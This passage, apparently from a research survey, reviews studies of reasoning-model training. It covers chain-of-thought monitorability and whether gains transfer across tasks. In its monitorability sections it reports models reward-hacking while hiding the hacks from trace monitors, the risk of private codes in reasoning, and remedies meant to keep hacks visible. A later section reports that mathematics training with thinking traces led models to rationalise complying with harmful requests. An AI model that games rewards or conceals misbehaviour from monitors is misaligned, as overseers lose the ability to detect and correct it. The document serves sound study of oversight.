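Small effects are hard to rule out because the training runs are so large. Two graders with slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so OpenAI's comparison could miss cases where the reasoning changes 1% of the scores. Redwood guesses that the whole run may have covered ten trillion tokens. In that case, up to 1.5 billion tokens would have received an altered score, possibly more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but a model may learn to sound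 confident much faster or slower than it learns to avoid a rare topic.

The stakes differ between the two companies. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or deploy. Anthropic, according to Redwood's earlier article, did not rely much on readable reasoning to support the claims in its risk report. Redwood also warns against focusing only on accidental grading, since training on earlier models' outputs and rewarding the output could each matter more.

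### Silent reward hacking in a Gemini run

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives evidence of the damage that OpenAI looked for and did not find. It analyses a small training run that exposed the reasoning to the reward and was not part of any production model. In the results Cheng quotes, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the run, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of its reward hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

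Together, the two trends make the change larger than it looks. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end. The model would have mentioned about 80 of them, down from 89, and left about 46 unmentioned, up from 11. Someone who counted hacks by reading the traces would have seen a small drop, even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run where the reward did not score the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in the other run, and the comparison makes reinforcement learning in general an unlikely cause. But each condition had only one small run, so chance differences could explain part of the gap.

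These results are compatible with OpenAI's. In the Gemini run, hacks could earn reward and the reward could depend on what the model wrote about them, which are the two conditions for a conflict. OpenAI's affected grader scored a small share of responses, and OpenAI measured monitorability on a fixed set of tests instead of counting unmentioned hacks in the training run. Counting them, as Google did, might have been more sensitive to the rare omissions that worry Redwood.

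### Rewarding an accurate verdict

If a text reward can make traces less faithful, a differently designed one might make them more faithful. One option is to reward the model when a monitor judges it correctly. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested a reward of +1 when the monitor's verdict matches the truth and −1 when it does not. The table compares this reward with a penalty of 1 for each response the monitor flags.

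| What the model did | Monitor's verdict | Penalty for being flagged | Reward for an accurate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | Innocent | 0 | +1 |
| Solved the task | Hack | −1 | −1 |
| Hacked the task | Hack | −1 | +1 |
| Hacked the task | Innocent | 0 | −1 |

A model that hacks earns more reward under the penalty if the monitor misses the hack, but more under the accuracy reward if the monitor catches it. The accuracy reward therefore does not conflict with a task reward that the model can earn by hacking. It is meant only to keep the hack visible and does not discourage it.

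This reward requires someone to know the truth about each training response, and it helps only with the kinds of behaviour that the labels cover. But reading the reasoning is most valuable for catching misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Anwar and colleagues use the reward as an optimistic benchmark, but in a later paper they report that earlier work by MacDermott and colleagues found only limited and inconsistent gains. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the model little information about how to change its trace.

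### Rewarding text that predicts the output

The method that Anwar and colleagues propose needs no labels and no monitor. It rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output, which they measure by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. GRPO already samples a group of $n$ traces and outputs for each prompt $x$. The reward compares how likely output $o_i$ is after its own trace with how likely it is, on average, after all the traces in the group:

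$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)\right].$$

If, in a group of four traces, a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\log(0.8/0.3)\approx0.98$. If the traces are interchangeable filler, the output is equally likely after each of them and the reward is 0. Yu and colleagues similarly gave a reward when an answer depended on its trace, but they compared the trace with shortened versions of itself instead of with other traces.

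A trace can be informative about the output without helping a monitor. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of four programs. Two use a loop and two use recursion, and in each pair one program solves the task in general while the other works only for the known tests. A trace that reveals only "loop" halves the possibilities, as does one that reveals only "works for the known tests". Both earn $\log 2$, but only the second helps someone looking for cheating.

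Anwar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let $Y$ be the property that the monitor is looking for, and let $\delta$ be how much an ideal monitor's accuracy improves when it reads the trace as well as the prompt. Then

$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)},$$

where $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the information that the trace adds about $Y$ once the prompt is known. The total information about the output is the sum of this quantity and the information about everything else in the output. Raising the total therefore makes room for better monitoring but does not guarantee it. Taken to the extreme, the reward could also make the model copy its output into its trace. Anwar and colleagues did not see this happen, and suggest that the model has not fully settled on its output while it is still reasoning.

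One experiment trained a 7B Qwen model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor that read the traces also contributed to the reward. With only those two rewards, the model learned to exploit the fault while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding the information reward reduced the hacking and made the traces more open. Across the environments tested, the information reward kept the reasoning roughly as monitorable as the accuracy reward did, without needing the accuracy reward's labels.

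### Repairing damaged reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, applied this reward in a separate stage of training to models whose reasoning had already become less informative. They capped the rewards within each group at the 75th percentile, so that differences among the most informative traces no longer affect the update and the model learns mainly from its worst ones. They also limited how far training could change the outputs that follow a given trace. Without that limit, the model could earn the reward by developing a private code in which a harmless phrase signals a particular output.

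A model that was hacking silently can improve under this objective either by continuing to hack and describing the hack, or by switching to an honest solution with a matching trace. The reward favours neither, so a more monitorable model is not necessarily better behaved.

In their first test, they trained gpt-oss-120b for 200 steps with a length penalty that shortened its correct answers, then applied the new training stage. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated each trace from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace rated 4 and 1 scores 2.

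| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of the loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The length penalty reduced the score on all three tests, as the conflict framework would predict if some of the deleted text contained necessary steps. The repair recovered about half of the loss on GPQA, the source of its training questions, and less elsewhere. These changes are modest, since the scores fell by at most 0.31 and recovered by at most 0.18 on a four-point scale. Rating coverage also doesn't show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote, so a complete but invented derivation would score well.

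In the second test, which used a more direct measure, Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming tasks while a monitor penalized suspicious reasoning. They chose a version that often failed hidden tests but showed no sign of this in its traces. They then applied the information reward and measured how well a fixed monitor could identify the hacks.

| Model | Hacks flagged | Other responses flagged |
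|---|---|---|
| After pressure from the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward, no limit on changes to outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward, with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the limit, which has far fewer false alarms and solves more problems honestly. The version without the limit scores higher on OpenAI's g-mean², at 0.44 against 0.36. Which version is better depends on how common hacks are. If one response in ten is a hack, about half of the flags are correct with the limit and fewer than a quarter without it. The repair is only partial, since the monitor still misses more than 60% of the repaired model's hacks.

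Longer traces do not explain the gain. When the team rewarded the model simply for writing more, its traces reached the same average length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its hacks.

Repairing recent damage may be easier than improving an ordinary model, since the original habits could still be present beneath the new ones. Anwar and colleagues therefore also trained undegraded models. Monitors that read the reasoning, and probes that read the network's activations, became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks, and the reasoning affected the final answer more often. On GPQA, the gpt-oss model did not become meaningfully better at controlling its reasoning on request once they allowed for length. Greater control would be a concern because a model that learned to write informative traces at will might also learn to withhold the information.

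### Rewarding steps that the documents support

Some rewards for "faithful" reasoning don't measure whether the text reflects how the model reached its answer. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies questions that require combining facts from several documents, and defines a step as faithful if it uses only the evidence needed to answer the question. This checks whether the text agrees with its sources. A model could pick an answer from a pattern in the question, cite the right documents afterwards, and still pass.

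Their method has two parts. The first is an outcome reward that depends on how well the model did before training. If it was right on a share $x_0$ of questions and gave false answers on a share $y_0$, a right response earns $y_0$, a false one loses $x_0$, and wrongly declining to answer earns 0. On a question that the documents can answer, answering with a probability $p$ of being right earns on average

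$$p\,y_0-(1-p)\,x_0,$$

which is positive only if $p>x_0/(x_0+y_0)$. Llama-3.1-8B started with 54.1% right and 32.8% false on MuSiQue, the collection used for training, which puts the threshold at 0.62. Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% and 16.3%, so its threshold is 0.78. The reward thus sets a confidence threshold of the kind that Kalai and colleagues proposed, and sets it higher for a model that already makes few false claims.

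In the second part, a verifier checks each step against the required evidence. If the response has a positive advantage, only the supported steps get credit. If it has a negative advantage, only the unsupported steps are penalized. An unsupported step therefore gets no credit for preceding a right answer, and a supported step isn't penalized for a later mistake.

During training, the share of supported steps in Qwen's traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5%. It did not improve meaningfully under an ordinary outcome reward or the three-way reward of Wei and colleagues. The increase is large, but the reward directly targets this share, so the result mainly shows that the model can learn what the verifier checks.

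The answers provide a more independent test. The next table gives the average percentages of correct responses and false answers on three collections. Some questions in each collection had no answer in the documents, and the correct response to those was to decline. FSPO and KnowRL are earlier methods that reward factually accurate reasoning.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, right / false | Qwen2.5-7B, right / false |
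|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 / 30.4 | 67.8 / 16.2 |
| Outcome reward | 80.7 / 16.1 | 82.8 / 14.4 |
| Three-way reward | 81.2 / 13.1 | 82.2 / 9.3 |
| FSPO | 73.0 / 11.8 | 66.0 / 18.3 |
| KnowRL | 78.7 / 17.7 | 75.8 / 20.1 |
| FaithRL | 84.3 / 9.8 | 82.4 / 7.3 |

For both models, FaithRL produced the fewest false answers, with little or no drop in correct ones. Rewarding factual accuracy worked much less well. With Qwen, both methods that did this produced more false answers than the untrained model and a smaller share of correct answers than the plain outcome reward. Gui and colleagues argue that a chain of true statements can be irrelevant to the question, and that rewarding true statements does nothing to prevent this.

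Most of FaithRL's reduction in false answers comes from its outcome reward. With Qwen, the outcome reward alone cut false answers from 14.4% to 8.8% but also lowered correct answers to 79.8%. The step rule alone did worse, with 12.0% false and 77.8% correct. Combining the two gave 7.3% false and 82.4% correct, so the step rule seems to help mainly by recovering correct answers lost under the stricter outcome reward.

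The method also needs training questions with labelled evidence, which few subjects have. The verifier is a smaller burden, since training with it took 13.7% more GPU time than training on the ordinary outcome reward. The GSM8K word problems involve no documents, so Gui and colleagues had a language model compare each sentence with a reference solution instead. Among correct answers, the share of matching steps was 68.3% after FaithRL and 52.3% after training on the outcome reward. A step that matches the reference is probably sound, but neither this check nor the one against documents can show that the model relied on the step.

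## Do the gains carry over to tasks outside the training data?

Rewards apply only to the training problems, which are mostly mathematics and code because a program can check the answers. What a model learns from them might also help with harder or altered versions of the same tasks, with other subjects that need reasoning, or with ordinary work such as conversation and following instructions. A model can improve at one of these and get worse at another.

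Most of the evidence comes from comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. These comparisons tend to change three things at once: the algorithm, the text the model learns from (someone else's solutions or its own attempts), and how much the model writes before it answers.

### New rules and harder puzzles

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is a major source of the belief that reinforcement learning transfers better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks whose rules they could change. In GeneralPoints, a card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In V-IRL, which simulates navigating real streets, training used compass directions and the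 test used left and right. Both methods started from the same partly fine-tuned checkpoint and used equal computation. The table gives success rates for GeneralPoints and accuracy per step for V-IRL, in per cent.

| Test under the new rule | Starting checkpoint | More supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
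| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The contrast comes more from the sharp drop in the supervised runs' scores than from the gains of reinforcement learning, which were 3 to 11 points. Practice at revising contributed to those gains, because a checker commented on each attempt during reinforcement learning and the model could try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one round of checking instead of ten, the gain on the text version of GeneralPoints shrank from 6.0 points to 0.5.

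Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and looked for its cause. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They suspected that the supervised models had learned to ignore the instructions, because these never changed during training. To test this, they built a version of Sokoban whose prompt asked for moves as numbers but whose scoring program accepted only the original words, such as "up". A fine-tuned Qwen model still succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it could solve the puzzles but was ignoring the instruction to use numbers.

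To remedy this, the team varied the rules during training, for instance by giving the four moves random names in every example. They also compared training on answers alone with training on chains of thought. The table shows the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11–13 | Five cards |
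|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | 19 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers only, varied rules | 89 | 9 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| Chains of thought | 80 | 28 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Chains of thought, varied rules | 98 | 40 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varying the rules fixed the failures on renamed moves and on face cards worth 5, but it hardly helped when face cards counted as 11 to 13, the rule Chu and colleagues tested. That rule also requires arithmetic with values that did not appear in the model's training. Written reasoning raised success from 6% to 86% without changing the algorithm. It also helped with five cards, but less reliably with harder Sokoban puzzles. On a larger grid with a single box, written reasoning lowered the Qwen model's success from 64% to 53% unless the rules were also varied.

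These results do not show that supervised training can work without reinforcement learning, because the chains of thought came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same puzzles with reinforcement learning. They also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these tests, which inflates the scores for every method.

### From mathematics to other subjects

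Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the contribution of reasoning traces more directly in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with correct responses from Qwen3-32B, each containing a long, exploratory thinking section followed by a worked solution. For comparison, they used a second data set with the same questions and solutions but no thinking sections. Both data sets included worked solutions, so neither trained models on answers alone. IFEval, in the last row, uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as a required format. Scores are percentages.

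| Test | 14B: base | 14B: without thinking | 14B: with thinking | 8B: base | 8B: without thinking | 8B: with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 17.0 | 66.0 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 47.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.5 | 40.3 | 55.1 | 29.1 | 31.8 | 31.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 44.1 | 48.3 | 63.3 | 39.7 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 64.2 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 54.8 | 63.7 | 56.6 |

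Training the 14B model on traces of mathematical thinking raised its programming score by 17.6 points, compared with 2.8 points from training on the solutions alone. The traces gave the 8B model no extra gain in programming, and a 1.7B model improved little or got worse on every test. Small models tended to learn to write at the length of the traces without getting the benefit.

Much of what transfers seems to be procedure rather than mathematical knowledge. When Ren and colleagues trained the 14B model on traces from Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used, its GPQA score rose from 44.1% to 53.0% and its AIME score rose to 41.7%. The game teaches no science and very little mathematics, but its traces are full of attempts, checks and backtracking.

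The length of training matters too. After one pass through the data, the 14B model had improved at mathematics, gained little elsewhere and got worse at following instructions. Most scores recovered over the next seven passes and ended above the base model's. With the number of updates fixed, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8%. Researchers who stop training early can therefore mistake a temporary dip for a failure to transfer.

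Transfer also depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time, keeping the algorithm and format fixed. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another subject. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting a program's output, and answering questions about tables mainly when trained on the same subject. The team's explanation is that pre-training had already covered the first three subjects thoroughly, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out what the model knew. Training on an equal mix of all six subjects worked about as well for each subject as training on that subject alone, or better.

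Even within the favoured subjects, training on other subjects mostly improved scores on easier tests. Harder training problems can also reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the hard mathematics problems, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but accuracy on HumanEval, a set of basic programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

In *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 8B models on symbolic exercises with no real-world content. The exercises covered deduction (finding truth values that satisfy a formula), induction (continuing a number sequence) and abduction (working back from a conclusion to premises that would explain it). They tested the models on realistic tasks in ordinary language, such as solving detective puzzles and checking claims from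 Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain on these tasks was 14.6 points.

Training on deduction transferred best, but only by a small margin. The best Qwen3-8B versions averaged 70.1% on the realistic tasks after deduction, 69.5% after induction and 69.3% after abduction. More surprisingly, the best averages for both models came from the traces of a teacher that solved only 33% of the deduction problems, and the team had not removed its wrong answers. This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that examples with wrong solutions can still teach useful habits. The study used only supervised training, so its results don't show whether training with a reward on the same exercises would transfer as well.

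### Conversation and following instructions

Gains in reasoning can come with losses on simpler tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They used supervised training for two versions, which learned to imitate correct responses that Qwen3-32B produced with its thinking mode on for one version and off for the other. They trained the third using GRPO with an outcome reward. Scores are percentages.

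| Test | Base | Supervised, thinking | Supervised, no thinking | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

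The model trained with reinforcement learning kept its ability to follow instructions, while both supervised versions lost about 27 points on IFEval. The supervised version without thinking lost as much as the one with it, so long reasoning traces cannot be the main cause of the loss.

Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 released models with a transferability index. It divides a model's average relative gain on some group of tests by its average relative gain on mathematics:

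$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{group}}=100\times\frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}},\qquad \Delta R=\text{average of }\frac{\text{new score}-\text{base score}}{\text{base score}}.$$

Models trained with reinforcement learning consistently scored higher on the index, but it uses relative gains, which exaggerate changes from a low starting point. In the team's own experiment, reinforcement learning scored +29.3 on four ordinary tests, mainly because CoQA rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. It is fairer to say that reinforcement learning preserved ordinary abilities and improved them slightly.

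Some of the supervised models' losses may also be formatting failures. HaluEval asks for yes-or-no judgements, so a score of 2.3% is far below chance, probably because the scoring program could not find an answer in many responses. Ren and colleagues trained the same base model on similar data for longer and measured 72.8% on HaluEval, up from 54.7%. Unusable answers are still a problem for users, but retraining a model's answer format is easier than restoring lost knowledge.

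In Ren and colleagues' experiments, all three models compared scored 3 to 7 points lower on IFEval when their training data included thinking traces than when it didn't. With the traces, the two Qwen models still improved, but by less, while InternLM2.5-20B fell from its starting score of 51.1% to 46.9%.

Resistance to harmful requests also fell, much more after training with thinking than without. The models often justified complying, for example by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". Such rationalisations appeared in 67.3% of responses to harmful requests after training with thinking, compared with 31.0% after training without it and 6.3% before training. The training problems were all mathematics, so Ren and colleagues suspect that the model learned to persist in general and treated its own refusal as another obstacle. Outcome rewards can spread other unwanted habits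 in a similar way. For example, Shi and colleagues' models stopped saying when a question had no answer.

### Why staying close to the original model may help

Huan and colleagues' explanation for the difference is drift, meaning how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They measured it partly with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same possible outputs. If $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one, one form of it is

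$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the two models' predictions are identical and grows as the trained model gives less probability to outputs that were likely under the original. On IFEval prompts, it was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after supervised training without thinking. The team also asked for a resignation email and counted the tokens in each response that ranked differently in the original model's predictions. There were 14 in the reinforcement-trained model's response and 158 in a supervised model's, including many instances of "Wait", which is irrelevant to the task.

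A third measure fits the explanation less well. It tracks how far the average internal activations move along their two main directions of variation. On ordinary tasks, the activations moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9) as after supervised training with thinking (38.2), even though the two models' scores were far apart.

A model can drift without becoming less accurate, because many questions have several good answers. Suppose the original model gives one right answer with probability 0.4, another with 0.1, and wrong answers with 0.5. Two trained models reach 90% accuracy. The first raises both right answers in proportion, to 0.72 and 0.18, and its divergence from the original is 0.51. The second has copied a teacher that usually gives the rarer answer, so its probabilities are 0.01 and 0.89, and its divergence is 2.06. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first result,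 since it can only reinforce answers that the model already samples.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested whether this drift predicts forgetting. They trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then measured how much worse each did on unrelated tests. The divergence on the new task accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting, and for 96% in a small image-classification experiment that they could run to completion.

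In the image experiment, the researchers could identify the correct labels closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained model matched reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on the data a model learns from than on the algorithm.

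How well drift predicts forgetting in language models is less settled. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across its models, methods and data sets, and some models that drifted further forgot less. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge they do not fully understand why drift on a new task should damage old abilities.

In the latest reply to the claim that supervised training memorises, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning typically uses many attempts at each problem, while supervised training often uses one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 kinds of general reasoning. Reinforcement learning with eight attempts per problem raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised training on one correct solution per problem did worse. When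 the supervised data contained as many attempts (about 138,000, of which roughly 98,000 had wrong final answers), the two methods transferred about equally well.

The best supervised mixture did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of the mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. Format again affects the scores. One supervised model got 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, where guessing should give about 10%. Hou and colleagues have shown that supervised training can pass on the benefits of reinforcement learning, but less clearly that it can replace reinforcement learning.

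### Comparisons that change only one thing

Several of these studies contain a comparison that holds two of the three factors roughly constant.

| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues: thinking kept or removed | Amount of reasoning | Algorithm, questions, final solutions |
| Lin and colleagues: answers or chains of thought | Room for reasoning | Algorithm, type of puzzle |
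| Cheng and colleagues: six training subjects | Data | Algorithm, room for reasoning |
| Shenfeld and colleagues: supervised training on outputs from reinforcement learning | Algorithm | Source of the text, room for reasoning |
| Huan and colleagues: supervised training or reinforcement learning | Algorithm and source of the text | Questions, starting model |
| Chu and colleagues: supervised training or reinforcement learning | Algorithm, source of the text, chance to revise | Task, starting model |

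The two best-known results, in the last two rows, are the least controlled. Huan and colleagues' experiment shows that briefly training a model to copy a stronger model's traces, a common practice, can damage ordinary abilities, but not that supervised training as such causes the damage. Ren and colleagues compared supervised training with GRPO, using the same questions, starting model and number of updates. Supervised training did better on all five reasoning tests, and the results on ordinary tasks were mixed. The two methods still used text from different sources and different amounts of computation.

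None of the six comparisons tests transfer to ordinary tasks after reinforcement learning both with and without room to reason. The effect of reasoning on transfer under a reward is therefore still largely inferred from supervised training.

### Instructions about the reasoning itself

IFEval checks only the response the user sees. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models also obey instructions about their chain of thought, such as a word limit, a required language or a ban on commas. Six open reasoning models followed such instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning traces on average, compared with 57.3% when the same instructions applied to the final response. No model ever wrote its reasoning in capital letters or in JSON, a structured data format, when asked to. Compliance was lower on harder questions.

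DeepSeek-R1, the model with the language-consistency reward, was an exception. It always reasoned in the requested language, which suggests that the reward matters. A small amount of supervised training on compliant traces also helped, raising gpt-oss-20b's compliance from 11% to 27%. Kwon and colleagues did not test the models before their reasoning training, so the study does not show that this training weakened an earlier ability. Low compliance frustrates users who want short or structured traces, but OpenAI welcomes it for the sake of monitoring.

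### Everyday and formal reasoning

Mathematics also teaches a particular idea of which inferences are valid. In formal logic, "you must tell the truth" implies "you must tell the truth or lie", because any statement A implies "A or B". Few people would accept that inference in conversation. Conversely, most people take "you may have cake or fruit" to mean that they may have cake, though this does not follow in standard logic.

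Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested seven open models on 200 such inferences of ten types. The reasoning models were almost always right where logic and everyday judgement agree, but matched everyday judgement much less often where the two conflict. In those cases, non-reasoning models prompted to think step by step often did better. In the hardest type, the premise is "2 + 2 is not 5" and the conclusion is that if 2 + 2 were 5, there would be a blue car outside. Reasoning models accepted this formally valid inference almost every time, and even the non-reasoning models rejected it less than half the time.

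A formal answer is not exactly a mistake when the question does not specify a standard. The team therefore told the models to judge by plausibility, relevance and common sense. They scored each model by subtracting its rate of everyday answers from its rate of formal answers on the conflicting cases, so a model that fully followed the instruction would score −1. No model scored below about −0.65, and the two gpt-oss models stayed near 0. Instructions to apply formal logic worked much better.

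The cause of this bias is uncertain. Ozeki and colleagues compare two pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models and say that each pair shares a base model. However, they list the Qwen models at different sizes, 80B and 30B, so the 32B OLMo pair is the cleaner comparison. Developers may also have trained the two versions in each pair with different examples and rewards. The formal bias could therefore come from an outcome reward on mathematics, from the worked examples that preceded it, or from long reasoning itself, which lets a model recall and apply the textbook rule.
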